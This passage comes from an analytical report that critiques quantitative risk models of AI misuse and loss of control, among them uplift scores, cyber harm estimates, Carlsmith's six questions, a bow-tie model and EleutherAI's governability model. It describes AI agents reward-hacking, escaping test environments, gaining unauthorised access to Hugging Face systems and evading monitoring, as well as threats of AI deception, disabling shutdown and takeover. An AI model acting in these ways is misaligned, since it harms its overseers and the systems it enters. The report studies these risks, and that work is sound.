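
The score includes failed attempts in its average, so it does not measure severity as defined here. An attempt with a 1% chance of causing 100 casualties has the same score as an attempt certain to cause one casualty. Kim and Potluri suggest comparing the score with the average number of casualties in a shooting, but that average covers only incidents that took place.

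The paper claims that the method is robust because a deviation of about 10% in the step probabilities changes the score by only about 1%. The derivation applies to deviations that average out to zero across the steps. If an analyst overestimates every step by 10%, the errors compound, and the score for a ten-step process is 2.6 times what it should be (1.1¹⁰). Larger errors seem possible, since human raters with PhDs put the chance of success for one type of weapon at 14 times the automated estimate.

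Kim and Potluri acknowledge that their method assumes the attacker follows the instructions without checking them or asking further questions, and that correct information is enough to estimate the risk. The trial in which AI gave novices only a modest and uncertain advantage in the laboratory is a reason to doubt the second assumption. Kim and Potluri describe the score as an order-of-magnitude estimate but argue that it is still reliable for assessing safety measures, because a higher chance of success always gives a higher score. That is true for a single type of weapon, but because the other terms are fixed, the chance of success alone would rank the safety measures in the same order.

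### Is the chance of success the critical input?

Anterola and colleagues calculate biological risk by multiplying the number of attacks per year (N), the chance that an attack succeeds (P), and the casualties per successful attack (H). They call P "the critical parameter for threshold design", meaning that it matters most in deciding when an AI model needs stronger safeguards. They argue that P is tied to a real outcome, can in principle be measured stage by stage, and is the parameter AI affects most immediately.

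When every stage of an attack must succeed, P cannot exceed the chance of success at the hardest stage. If that chance is 1%, P is at most 1% however much AI helps with the other stages. Anterola and colleagues therefore say that a threshold should depend on AI's effect at the hardest stages, most of which are physical or require practical skill. Information is less of an obstacle, and AI already provides much of it. They add that attackers may have alternative routes through some stages, which raises P, and that AI is already starting to lower the physical barriers.

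This is a good argument for measuring the hardest stages, but it does not show that P matters more than N or H, because doubling any of the three doubles the risk. Anterola and colleagues give no values for N or H in their biological model, so they cannot rank the three terms. The thresholds also depend on harm. Anthropic's higher threshold for biological weapons concerns damage far beyond that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19, so P alone is not enough to determine whether an AI model has reached it.

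P is also hard to measure in practice. In trials by Anthropic, experts with access to Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on their written protocols as those without it, and the ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 was 1.97. Anterola and colleagues point out that the samples were small and the ratios had no confidence intervals, so the difference could be noise.

### A test with the cyber figures

Their cyber model has values for all three terms, so we can use it to test the claim. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year without AI and divides this among ten types of attack. It then calculates the additional harm if the public can use an AI model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026:

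additional harm = extra attacks × their chance of success × harm per success

The total is $67.9 billion a year, of which $67.7 billion comes from the six types of attack that require the least skill. If the extra attacks of these six types succeeded only as often as attacks without AI, the additional harm would still be $55.3 billion. The larger number of attacks therefore accounts for about 82% of the increase, and the higher chance of success for 18%.

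However, the model applies the higher chance of success only to the extra attacks. If existing attackers also used AI and became equally successful, the total would rise to about $164 billion, and about two-thirds of it would depend on the higher chance of success. Whether P is the critical input therefore depends on which attackers benefit from AI. Anterola and colleagues build an assumption about this into the model's structure, so ranking the inputs would not show how much that assumption matters.

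They changed inputs only one or two at a time and did not run a Monte Carlo simulation. Their results nevertheless give a rough comparison:

| Input | Lowest and highest settings | Additional harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the AI model | Vetted customers only; anyone can download it | $0.3 billion to $136 billion |
| Cost of cybercrime without AI | $100 billion; $1 trillion a year | $14 billion to $136 billion |
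| Harm from the four lowest-skill attack types that AI defences prevent | 75%; none | $31 billion to $68 billion |
| Chance of success for extra ransomware and data-theft attacks on large organisations | 0; 0.6 | $50 billion to $68 billion |

The chance of success has the smallest effect, but the comparison is not entirely fair because the last row changes only two of the ten types of attack and the settings are not equally plausible. The effect of access also depends on guesses that Anterola and colleagues say they cannot support with data.

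There are two conflicting estimates of the chance of success in the last row. Claude Mythos Preview completed the simulated network attack in six of ten attempts, which gives 0.6, but multiplying the chances of the individual stages gives 0.084. Although this input is supposed to be critical, using the lower figure, about a seventh of the higher one, would reduce the total by only about 23%, from $67.9 billion to about $52.4 billion.

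P may still be the most practical basis for a threshold, because a developer can test whether its AI model completes a simulated attack but cannot measure how many criminals there are in the world. Anterola and colleagues propose stronger safeguards for any AI model that demonstrably completes the simulated attack at least some of the time, and say that this rule would stand even if their harm estimates changed. The rule is sensible, but it is based on what developers can measure, not on which input has the largest effect.

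### What the total hides about severity

In this model, AI cannot change how much harm a successful attack of a given type causes, but it changes the mix of attacks. Without AI, the average successful attack causes about $48,000 in harm. The extra successful attacks with AI average about $29,000, because most of them are phishing and other low-skill crimes.

Two of the model's ten types of attack cost more than $1 billion per attack: disruption of critical infrastructure ($3 billion) and compromise on a national scale ($10 billion). The model's figures imply about seven successful attacks of these two types a year without AI, which seems high. Anterola and colleagues chose the values so that all ten types add up to $500 billion. They also assume that AI gives little help to the most capable attackers, so it adds only 0.003 of these billion-dollar attacks a year, or about one every 380 years.

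Anterola and colleagues compare the additional $67.9 billion a year with SB 53's $1 billion threshold for a single incident, though they acknowledge that most of the annual total comes from small crimes. The choice of measure matters because, by their estimates, the annual total is 68 times the threshold, but AI hardly changes the number of incidents that would exceed it. A model with heavy-tailed losses for each type of attack might give a higher number of such incidents.

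Anterola and colleagues also set the benefits of AI for defenders to zero. To address this, they calculate that about $18 billion a year in additional harm would remain even if defensive AI cancelled all the additional harm from the four lowest-skill types of attack. That is still far above $1 billion, but it again compares an annual total with a single incident.

The table compares how the studies treat their inputs.

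| Model | Inputs that varied | Together or singly? | Can AI change severity? | Ranked occurrence and severity separately? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* | Attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage | Together, at three fixed levels of AI capability | Yes | No, it ranked the factors for total harm |
| Kim and Potluri | Chance of success at each step | Together, with harm and yearly rate fixed | No | No, it did not rank inputs |
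| Anterola and colleagues, cyber | Baseline cost, access, defence and some chances of success | One or two at a time | Only through the mix of attacks | No, it reported changes in total harm |
| Anterola and colleagues, biology | None, since the model has no values for attack frequency or harm | Neither | The model does not specify this | No |

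## What have models of loss of control found?

Nobody can count past losses of control, so these models break the event into conditions or safeguard failures and rely on experts to estimate how likely each one is. The result depends heavily on whether the inputs vary together. For example, a developer that does little safety testing probably also does little monitoring. Most of the models estimate only how likely the event is, and almost none rank the inputs by how much they affect its severity.

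### Six questions

In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk that AI systems take power from people by 2070. He multiplied the probabilities of "yes" for six questions, each of which assumes a "yes" to the ones before it:

1. Will it be feasible to build AI systems that plan ahead and understand their strategic situation?
2. Will people have good reasons to build them?
3. Will safe systems be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look useful?
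4. Will some of these systems seek power in ways that do great damage?
5. Will this go so far that humanity loses power for good?
6. Would that ruin humanity's long-term prospects?

His answers gave a risk of about 5%, which he later raised to about 10%.

For the 2022 essay *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates put an adapted version of the questions to 42 people interested in AI risk. Each of 5,000 simulations picked one respondent's answer to each question at random and multiplied the answers. About half of the simulated risks were below 3%, while around 5% were 50% or higher. The ordinary average was 9.6%, but Bates's headline figure was 1.6%.

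The lower figure is a geometric mean of odds. Bates converted each probability into odds, averaged the logarithms of the odds, and converted the result back into a probability. Readers of the essay objected that this is the wrong average for a bet or a decision. Suppose two theories are equally plausible, and one implies a risk of 1% and the other a risk of 50%. The ordinary average is 25.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 9.1%. Someone who has to act without knowing which theory is right faces a 25.5% chance of the event, and should use that figure to calculate expected loss. The geometric mean is easier to defend as a way to combine several people's forecasts of the same event, and Bates treated it only as a default.

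Bates was more interested in the spread of the results than in any average, and concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, published in 2023 by a project called Modelling Transformative AI Risk, explains why this conclusion can mislead. For two inputs x and y, the average of the product is:

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

If the inputs are independent, the covariance is zero, so being less certain about them does not change the average of the product, but it does lower the median. For example, if each of six inputs is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, the average of the product is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%, the same as if every input were known to be 50%. But the median is only 0.07%, because a typical draw has three low values and three high ones.

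The project's model shows the same pattern. With Carlsmith's answers, the median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75% as the developers added uncertainty, while the average hardly changed. They call the apparent fall in risk "an illusion". They also point out that if humanity survives only by solving six separate problems, more uncertainty about each one raises the median risk instead.

### Whose answers go together?

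Bates's simulations usually combined answers from different people. In a discussion of the essay, Bates reported that keeping each respondent's answers together raises the ordinary average from 9.6% to 17.3% and the geometric mean of odds from 1.6% to 2.3%. Some respondents skipped questions, so the two methods would not match exactly even if the answers were unrelated. But the near doubling of the average suggests that people who were pessimistic about one question tended to be pessimistic about others. If so, the covariance in the formula above is positive, and mixing respondents removes it.

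The cyber analysts in the previous section avoided this problem by drawing all the inputs in a run from one expert. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* still has the problem because it draws its six inputs independently. It draws each one from a bell curve, fitted on the log-odds scale to the answers that reviewers of Carlsmith's work gave to that question. It acknowledges that the inputs are probably correlated.

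Bates also used a form of the regional sensitivity analysis described earlier to find which questions separate low-risk results from high-risk ones, comparing the answers in simulations with a risk below 3% to those in simulations with a risk above 35%. Answers about the incentives to build advanced AI were nearly the same in both groups, so better evidence on incentives would not help much to distinguish them. Answers about containment, meaning whether people could stop an AI system that was trying to take over, differed clearly. Containment also explained most of the disagreement between the 14 respondents who considered themselves experts and the rest. The experts put the chance that containment would fail at about 75%, while the others put it at about 50%.

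This ranking is only approximate. Bates compared the curves by eye and reported no distance between them. The essay also names containment as the best question for separating the groups in one place, but names the difficulty of alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) in another. The ranking covers only whether a catastrophe happens, because the model counts every catastrophe the same and so no input can affect severity.

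### A bow-tie with 23 inputs

A more detailed model appeared in June 2026 as a preprint, without peer review. It is a bow-tie that runs to 2070 and has six threats on the left. An AI system might rapidly improve itself, seek power, deceive its overseers, become impossible to correct or disable its shutdown mechanism, or people might use an obedient system as a weapon. Each threat has a probability and two or three barriers that may fail. As in the earlier bow-tie example, the model multiplies the probabilities along each route and adds up the results. For deception, the most likely values are 0.2 for the threat and 0.6, 0.5 and 0.45 for the failure of its three barriers, which together add 2.7 percentage points to the total. The six threats and 17 barriers make 23 inputs, all with triangular distributions. Across 1,000 iterations, the total had a median of 12.8% and a 90% interval from 11.3%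 to 14.4%.

The interval is narrow mainly because the simulation draws all 23 inputs independently, so high and low values mostly cancel out. The developers took the narrowness as a sign of robustness, and contrasted it with a range of 10% to 80% from an earlier survey of experts. When they moved the six threat probabilities together from their lowest to their highest values, the result rose from 8.2% to 17.9%. If all 23 inputs rose and fell together, the published ranges would give a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%.

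Complete dependence is unrealistic too, but some of the inputs clearly should vary together. Techniques for keeping advanced AI aligned appear as a barrier to three threats, with the same range each time. The simulation draws a separate value for each threat, as if the techniques could work well against self-improvement and badly against deception in the same future. It would be better to draw one value and use it for all three.

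Little evidence supports the ranges. The developers note that for many barriers they found no direct source and inferred the values. They based their range for the chance that containment fails, 50% to 70%, partly on a role-playing game in which one person pretends to be an AI system and tries to persuade another to let it out.

In the sensitivity analysis, the developers set each of five groups of inputs, one group at a time, to its lowest and highest values. The table adds results for two groups they left out, calculated from the published ranges.

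| Group | Number of inputs | Change in the probability of losing control | Tested by the developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six threat probabilities | 6 | −36% to +40% | Yes |
| Limits on computing power and model size | 3 | About ±11.5% | No |
| Alignment techniques | 3 | About ±10.5% | Yes |
| Interpretability and monitoring | 2 | About ±7% | No |
| International governance | 2 | About ±5–6% | Yes |
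| Shutdown mechanisms | 2 | About ±5–6% | Yes |
| Access control and licensing | 1 | About ±4% | Yes |

The developers reported that alignment techniques were the second most influential group, but limits on computing power would have ranked slightly higher. The threat probabilities rank first partly because that group has six inputs, while access control has only one.

The model is simple enough to calculate first-order Sobol indices from the published input ranges. The probability that people use AI as a weapon, a form of misuse, has the highest index, at about 20% of the variance in the model's output. The probability of deception is next, at about 14%, and all six threat probabilities together account for 56%. Weaponisation comes first because its range is the widest relative to its centre and because it faces only two barriers, while every other threat faces three.

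### A severity score that includes the probability

The right side of the bow-tie shows six consequences, from economic breakdown to extinction, each with a severity between 7 and 10 and two or three barriers. The developers report an "expected severity" of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10, with a 90% interval of 1.75 to 1.96, which they describe as conditional on the loss of control. They conclude that the barriers keep the average outcome in the low-to-moderate range.

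Their formula does not support this description. It multiplies each consequence's severity by the failure probabilities of its barriers and by the probability of losing control. With the most likely values, the severities multiplied by the barrier failure probabilities add up to 14.1. Multiplying this by the 12.8% probability of losing control gives 1.80, close to the published 1.85. The score is therefore a kind of expected loss, and it is low mainly because the model's probability of losing control is low.

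The figure that is actually conditional on a loss of control, 14.1, is above the top of the scale because it adds up six consequences that can happen together. On average, 1.6 of the six follow a loss of control, with an average severity of 8.7. If their barriers fail independently, at least one consequence follows in 85% of cases, and at least one of the two with the maximum severity of 10 follows in 44%. These results are much worse than 1.85 out of 10 suggests, and a government that believed the published description might see little value in emergency plans for a loss of control.

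The published interval for the score is also narrower than the formula implies. The score is proportional to the probability of losing control, which varies by about 12% either way, so the score should vary by at least as much. It varies by only about 6%. The simulation may have held the probability fixed when it calculated severity.

Using this score to rank the inputs for severity would be a mistake, because every threat probability would affect the score but not how bad a loss of control is. The developers did not attempt such a ranking, and ran their sensitivity analysis only for the left side of the bow-tie.

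A proper ranking of inputs by their effect on severity can use the conditional total of 14.1 as its output. With the severities fixed at their published values, no single input stands out. The two barriers against AI systems permanently imposing their own values together account for about 26% of the variance, and the two barriers against cascading failures across different systems account for about 22%. None of these four barriers appears in the ranking for occurrence.

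That separation comes from the structure of the model, which has no input for AI capability. A system capable enough to get past testing and monitoring would probably also be better at resisting emergency isolation. Capability would then affect both whether people lose control and how severe the outcome is, so the most severe outcomes would be more likely in the futures where people lose control.

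### Five stages from a shortcut to an incident

In July 2026, AI agents taking part in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026), in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, built a model of this kind of incident. It has five stages, and an incident requires all of them:

1. The agent chooses a forbidden shortcut to a better score (reward hacking).
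2. It gets out of its test environment.
3. It obtains access that it can use.
4. It keeps that access for long enough to act.
5. Nobody detects it in time.

Seven inputs determine the probabilities of the stages: the agent's capability, the pressure to score well, the difficulty of the task, and weaknesses in isolation, credentials (such as passwords and access keys), monitoring and authorisation. Each stage's probability comes from a logistic function, which keeps it between 0 and 1. The model includes some dependence between stages, because capability affects the first four and monitoring affects the last two.

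Ozer and colleagues simulated 100,000 runs for each of four sets of controls:

| Controls | Share of runs with an incident |
|---|---|
| All weak | 2.50% |
| Strong network isolation, others weak | 1.87% |
| Strong monitoring, others weak | 1.09% |
| All strong | 0.30% |

They stress that these percentages are not forecasts, since they chose all the distributions and coefficients by judgement. To check that the percentages are plausible, they compare them with the experiment by Denison and colleagues, in which language models tampered with their rewards in 45 of 32,768 trials, or 0.14%. The result for weak controls is 18 times as high, and the experiment did not cover break-ins, so the check is not very informative.

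To test the model's robustness, Ozer and colleagues repeated the simulations 300 times, each time multiplying every coefficient by a random factor between 0.75 and 1.25. Strong controls throughout always had the lowest rate of incidents and weak controls throughout the highest, with a reduction between the two of 74% to 98%. The size of the reduction is useful, but the order was almost certain in advance, because every control in the model reduces risk and a 25% change in the coefficients cannot make one harmful. A better test would be whether strong monitoring always reduces incidents more than strong isolation, which does depend on the coefficients, but they do not report this.

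### What the correlations can distinguish

For their sensitivity analysis, Ozer and colleagues took the runs with weak controls and calculated the correlation between each input and whether an incident happened. Correlations with a rare yes-or-no outcome are small even for important inputs. With 100,000 runs, each correlation here has a standard error of about 0.003.

The published equations make it easy to analyse the computed probability of an incident instead. The last column of the table gives each input's estimated share of the variance in the logarithm of that probability, using a linear approximation around the inputs' average values.

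| Input | Correlation with an incident | Approximate share of log-variance |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.088 | 77% |
| Monitoring weakness | 0.034 | 9% |
| Credential weakness | 0.022 | 5% |
| Pressure to score well | 0.021 | 4% |
| Task difficulty | 0.017 | 3% |
| Isolation weakness | 0.013 | 2% |
| Authorisation weakness | 0.005 | Less than 1% |

Both columns give the same order, but only the last column shows how far capability is ahead. Several of the correlations are too close to rank. Credential weakness and pressure to score well are practically tied, and the correlation for authorisation weakness is only about one and a half standard errors from zero. The paper's abstract lists authorisation among the greatest influences on risk, although authorisation comes last in the paper's results.

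Capability ranks first largely because it appears in four of the five equations. This may well be realistic, since a more capable agent should be better at most stages. But Ozer and colleagues assumed this in building the model, so the ranking is not independent evidence for it. Authorisation appears only in the last stage, where weak monitoring already makes detection unlikely, so it can have little effect.

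The model does not measure severity. An agent that reads one file and an agent that takes over a hundred servers both count as one incident. Adding severity would probably change the role of the last two stages. An agent that keeps its access for a month can do more damage than one that loses it after an hour, so monitoring would affect both whether an incident happens and how severe it is. The current model treats persistence and detection as yes-or-no events and does not record their duration.

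The number of agents is also missing. According to the investigation that Ozer and colleagues cite, about 1,200 agents exchanged messages in the July incident and about 700 joined the intrusion. Even at 0.30% per run, the chance of at least one incident in 1,200 independent runs would be 97%. This figure is only illustrative, because real agents that share an environment and exchange messages are not independent. But it shows that an incident can be unlikely in any one run and still be nearly certain over a whole test programme. Anyone modelling occurrence should state which of these two probabilities they are estimating.

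### Latin hypercube sampling in AI risk models

The bow-tie model, the model of Ozer and colleagues and Bates's simulations all use simple random draws. Latin hypercube sampling seems to be rare in AI risk models, and the only likely example here is the model in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*. Its developers built it in the program Analytica and describe its calculations as Monte Carlo simulation, without mentioning Latin hypercube sampling. But according to the Analytica documentation page *Monte Carlo and probabilistic simulation*, the program's default method is "median Latin hypercube" sampling, which takes the midpoint of each slice instead of a random point. The model uses this method unless its developers changed the default.

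Latin hypercube sampling should be more precise than simple random sampling for the bow-tie model, although the documentation warns that it may be no better with more than about five uncertain inputs. The model has 23 inputs, but they hardly interact because it adds up six small products with narrow ranges. The inputs' separate effects account for almost 99% of the variance. By Stein's formula, 1,000 Latin hypercube runs would estimate the average as precisely as more than 70,000 random ones.

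Latin hypercube sampling would have improved the bow-tie model's estimates little in practice. With 1,000 random runs, the standard error of the average is already below 0.04 percentage points, which is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. In the model of Ozer and colleagues, the linear effects of the inputs explain only about 1% of the variance in the yes-or-no outcome, and nearly all the rest is chance. Latin hypercube sampling would make almost no difference there unless the analysis used the computed probability instead of the yes-or-no outcome.

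These models rarely use the method, but this is not a serious fault because they run quickly. Their main weaknesses are the choice of ranges and the assumption of independence, which a better sampling plan does not fix.

### Loss of control without a single event

All the models so far treat loss of control as something that either happens or does not. Carlsmith's fourth question, for example, has a threshold of $1 trillion in damage. Participants in a workshop on *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* thought that this question fits badly with a quiet takeover, in which an AI system gains influence through persuasion and economic pressure. They also asked whether money spent on defence should count towards the $1 trillion. Like the legal thresholds discussed earlier, this one makes whether an event counts as having happened depend partly on how severe it is.

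*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) treats loss of control as a matter of degree. *dynamical models of ai governability*, a blog post from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, models it this way by calculating a level instead of a yes-or-no result. It divides the AI labour used to build new AI systems into two pools. Cooperative labour helps people oversee and correct the next generation of systems, and uncooperative labour makes this harder. Each pool tends to reproduce itself. Cooperative labour also produces some uncooperative systems by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage, while monitoring and repair move labour back to the cooperative pool.

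With EleutherAI's central estimates, the uncooperative share settles at about 25%. EleutherAI sets a high-risk threshold at 10% and says that the exact figure is somewhat arbitrary. Any one of three changes would bring the share just below it:

- halving the leakage
- making uncooperative labour about 30% less effective at reproducing itself
- making detection and repair three to six times as effective

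A given percentage change in reproduction therefore changes the share most, followed by the same change in leakage, then in detection and repair. This comparison changes one input at a time from the central estimates, so it has the weaknesses described earlier, and it doesn't account for how uncertain each input is. EleutherAI did run a Monte Carlo simulation over the uncertain inputs, and found that futures above and below the threshold are both plausible. It concludes that leakage and the growth of uncooperative systems matter more than those systems' ability to evade detection.

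The same runs of this model could produce both rankings. For occurrence, the output would be whether the uncooperative share ever exceeds 10%. For severity, it could be the highest share reached or how long the share stays above the threshold. The two rankings would not be fully separate, because the same inputs drive both, and raising the threshold to 20% could change the occurrence ranking. The uncooperative share is also not itself a harm, and converting it into deaths or money would require inputs that the model does not have.

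A model can also estimate how quickly control is lost. EleutherAI measures time by the growth of AI labour, starting when AI contributes as much to AI development as people do. In the median failing future, the uncooperative share passes 20% when AI labour has grown to ten times its starting level, which takes about 1.4 years if growth is exponential. In the fastest, it takes about five months. The time available to react could affect severity a great deal, but neither the bow-tie nor the five-stage model includes it.

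EleutherAI acknowledges that some of its assumptions are doubtful. The model treats all misbehaviour by AI systems as self-reproducing, which is not true today, so its estimate of the uncooperative share is too high. It also leaves out differences in how well kinds of misbehaviour spread, and these differences could make a takeover much more likely. Both problems concern reproduction, the input with the strongest effect. EleutherAI recommends measuring a reproduction number for each way uncooperative behaviour can pass between systems, such as through contaminated training data. It also recommends retesting old AI systems with new methods to find out how much misbehaviour the original tests missed.

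### Misuse and loss of control in one model

Where a model draws the line between misuse and loss of control affects its estimates of both. The bow-tie model counts the use of AI as a weapon as a cause of lost control, and this threat contributes about 19% of the total probability. Bates excluded catastrophes that people cause deliberately. A higher chance that someone orders an AI system to destroy humanity can therefore raise the bow-tie model's estimate of loss of control, but it lowers the estimate in Bates's model, which puts such a catastrophe in a different category.

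*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) covers six categories of risk in one framework: sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, cyberattacks, environmental risk, geopolitical risk, and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It describes each risk along the same dimensions, maps the causal steps from its source to the harm, and compares it with a historical precedent. The framework is useful for checking whether a scenario is missing or appears twice. But the pathways have no probabilities, so they cannot be used to rank inputs.

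The paper also defines a catastrophe by its size, such as several million deaths. Someone who added numbers and wanted to rank the factors that decide whether the event happens separately from those that decide how large it is would have to define the event as a step in the pathway, such as the release of a pathogen or the failure of a shutdown.

A joint model would also need inputs that affect both kinds of risk, such as AI capability and the quality of a developer's security. Weak security could let criminals steal an AI model or let the model escape. If separate models of misuse and loss of control each draw these inputs independently, adding up their results gives the right average but understates the uncertainty in the total.

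Jackson and colleagues point out that for catastrophic AI risks, people dispute both the values of the main inputs and the structure of the scenarios. Changing the structure can change the result without any new evidence. The average risk in the six-question model fell from 9.8% to 6.7% when a later version allowed for the passage of time. That drop is about as large as the width of the bow-tie model's 90% interval. An analyst can include disagreements about structure in a sensitivity analysis by building two or more versions of the model and treating the choice between them as another input.

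## What decisions can the two rankings support?

Ranking inputs by how much they contribute to the uncertainty is not enough to decide which ones to measure or change. The top-ranked input may not be worth measuring, and changing an input can be well worth it even if that input contributes nothing to the uncertainty.

### Uncertainty and leverage

In the earlier ransomware example, the cost per attack contributes most to the uncertainty in expected loss and the number of criminal groups contributes least, but halving either one halves the expected loss. To choose between them, a government has to know whether it can halve each one and how much that would cost.

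Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), working for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, defined two measures of a safety feature's importance. One measures how much the feature could further reduce the risk, by comparing the present risk with the risk if the feature never failed. The other measures how much the feature contributes to keeping the risk at its present level, by comparing the present risk with the risk if the feature always failed.

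Suppose an accident requires several safeguards to fail, and one of them is known to fail exactly 1% of the time. That safeguard comes last in any variance ranking because its failure rate is not uncertain, but removing it would make the accident 100 times as likely.

Halving frequency and halving severity have the same effect on expected loss, but not on other results. In this invented example, attacks arrive at random at an average rate of 0.2 a year and cost $100 million each:

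| | No change | Halve frequency | Halve severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Chance of at least one attack in ten years | 86% | 63% | 86% |
| Standard deviation of annual loss | $45 million | $32 million | $22 million |
| Cost of each attack | $100 million | $100 million | $50 million |

With two attacks expected in ten years, the probability of at least one is 1 − e⁻², or 86%. A company that could survive a loss of $50 million but not one of $100 million should probably prefer to halve severity, while a government that considers even one attack unacceptable should prefer to halve frequency.

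### The value of learning an input

Research on an input is useful to a decision-maker only if some possible answer would change the decision. Decision analysts measure this with the expected value of partial perfect information. In the form given in *Unbiased Monte Carlo estimation for the expected value of partial perfect information* (2016), with slightly different notation, the value of learning input i is:

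V_i = E[ max_a E(u(X, a) | X_i) ] − max_a E[u(X, a)]

Here a is an action, X stands for all the inputs, and u is the utility of the result, such as the negative of the total cost. The first term is the average utility if the decision-maker learns the true value of X_i before choosing, and the second is the average utility if she has to choose now. A real study never removes all the uncertainty, so V_i is the most that research on X_i could be worth.

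Suppose a company expects one attack a year. The average cost of an attack is either $10 million or $100 million, with even odds. The company can buy a safeguard for $2 million a year, which will stop either 60% of attacks or none, also with even odds.

| What the company learns first | Best decision | Average total cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Buy | $40.5 million |
| The cost of an attack | Buy, whatever the answer | $40.5 million |
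| Whether the safeguard works | Buy only if it works | $39.5 million |

With the safeguard in place, the cost of an attack accounts for 86% of the log-variance in expected loss, and the safeguard's effectiveness accounts for 14%. Yet learning the cost of an attack is worth nothing, because the safeguard saves more than $2 million on average even if attacks cost little. Learning whether the safeguard works is worth $1 million a year. If the safeguard cost $5 million, the shares of variance would be the same, but the company would not want it if attacks cost little, so learning the cost of an attack would also be worth $1 million a year.

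*Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result in two real applications. The first compared three possible sites for a nuclear waste store in Switzerland by the probability that erosion would expose the waste within a million years. The rate at which the rock is rising had a large Sobol index at every site, but its information value was zero because the same site was safest at every rate. No other input was worth further study for this choice either. The analysis covered only erosion, one of 13 criteria in the actual selection.

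The second application was a flood basin on the Danube. At a discount rate of 2% a year, learning the amount of indirect flood damage was worth up to €215,000. At 1%, future benefits counted for more, and the basin was so clearly worthwhile that this information was worth almost nothing, although the Sobol indices stayed the same. The information was worth most at about 2.5%, where the basin's costs and benefits were nearly equal.

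Inputs that affect only a rejected option can also be worth studying. In an invented example by Straub and colleagues, the best choice among three flood defences is the mid-priced one. The strength of the cheapest defence is the most valuable input to learn about, because that defence might turn out to be good enough. Its strength would score zero in a ranking of inputs for losses under the chosen defence.

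Sobol indices match information values only when the decision-maker must choose a number and the penalty is proportional to the square of the error. For most choices about AI, such as whether to release a model, an analyst should calculate the information value directly. The Monte Carlo runs used for the Sobol indices usually provide enough data. It is harder to agree on a list of actions and on what counts as a good result. The analyst should also test groups of inputs, because learning two inputs together can be valuable even when learning either one alone is worthless.

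### Prevention and mitigation

The two rankings are most useful when different people are responsible for preventing an event and for limiting the damage. In the earlier four-input illustration, AI capability and exposure tied in the ranking for expected loss. With separate rankings, an agency that tries to prevent attacks would look first at how attackers use AI, and an agency that handles recovery would look first at how much an attack can reach. Each agency would then have to check whether better information could change its plans.

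*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that AI developers' safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect what happens when it fails. Even very reliable prevention is likely to fail at some point if it has to work often enough, as in the earlier example of 1,200 agent runs. Most of the loss-of-control models in the previous section cover only whether an event happens, so a sensitivity analysis of them would show no benefit from emergency response, however useful it was in reality. Mengesha accepts that prevention still deserves priority for risks to humanity's existence, and it is hard to see what reducing the severity of extinction would mean.

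### Insurance limits

Insurers usually cap what they pay for one event, and the cap affects which rankings matter to them. Suppose an attack costs either $20 million or $200 million. With a cap of $10 million, the insurer pays $10 million in both cases, so only the inputs for occurrence affect its expected payments. With a cap of $100 million, it pays either $20 million or $100 million, so the inputs for severity also affect them.

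Under the lower limit, the policyholder bears the remaining $10 million or $190 million, so it needs the severity ranking to decide how much cover to buy, even if the insurer hardly needs that ranking to set the price. If nobody can narrow down the severity, an insurer may offer only a low limit, leaving the largest losses to the policyholder or the state.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a test result at which a developer has to add safeguards. If AI capability ranks high for occurrence, the test should measure whether an attack would succeed. The proposal described earlier is an example, since it would require stronger safeguards once an AI model completes a simulated attack. If capability ranks high for severity, the test should also measure scale, such as how many systems the model could attack at once.

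A high rank does not show where the threshold should be, because it summarises capability's effect over the whole range. For example, the probability of an attack might barely change up to a benchmark score of 70% and then rise steeply. The analyst can find where the rise starts by plotting the probability of the event against capability, averaged over the other inputs, and can do the same for severity. If severity starts to rise at a lower score than probability does, the developer may need to prepare its emergency response before it needs the stronger safeguards.

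Some thresholds depend on likelihood alone. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or that it considers less likely than once in 100,000 years. Under such a rule, an error in one input to the likelihood estimate can exclude a risk from the assessment, however severe it would be.

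### Errors in the model's structure

So far we have assumed that the equations are roughly right. We can't tell from any ranking of a model's inputs that an important input or connection is missing.

Carlsmith's six questions, described in the previous section, cover whether each step towards a catastrophe happens but not the order in which competing events happen. The later version mentioned there, which lowered the estimated risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe from 9.8% to 6.7%, turns them into a race between three outcomes: a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, an unrelated catastrophe such as a pandemic, and a complete solution to the alignment problem. Whichever comes first rules out the others. The model uses probabilities and dates from a 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk. It fixes the probability of each step at its average and varies only the dates, so that any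 change in the result comes from the new structure.

The estimate fell because the survey answers about dates varied widely. The median date was 2060 for solving alignment and between 2054 and 2057 for a catastrophe, so a model that used only the medians would always have the solution arrive too late. But in about a fifth of the answers, the solution came first. Moving the arrival of advanced AI from 2024 to 2070 also roughly halved the risk, which a sensitivity analysis of the original model could not have shown because that date was not one of its inputs.

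The lower figure may not be closer to the truth. The new model assumes that researchers solve alignment in a single step and permanently, and its developer admits that some of the survey questions were ambiguous. Part of the probability also moved to other catastrophes, so the total danger fell by less than the difference between the two figures.

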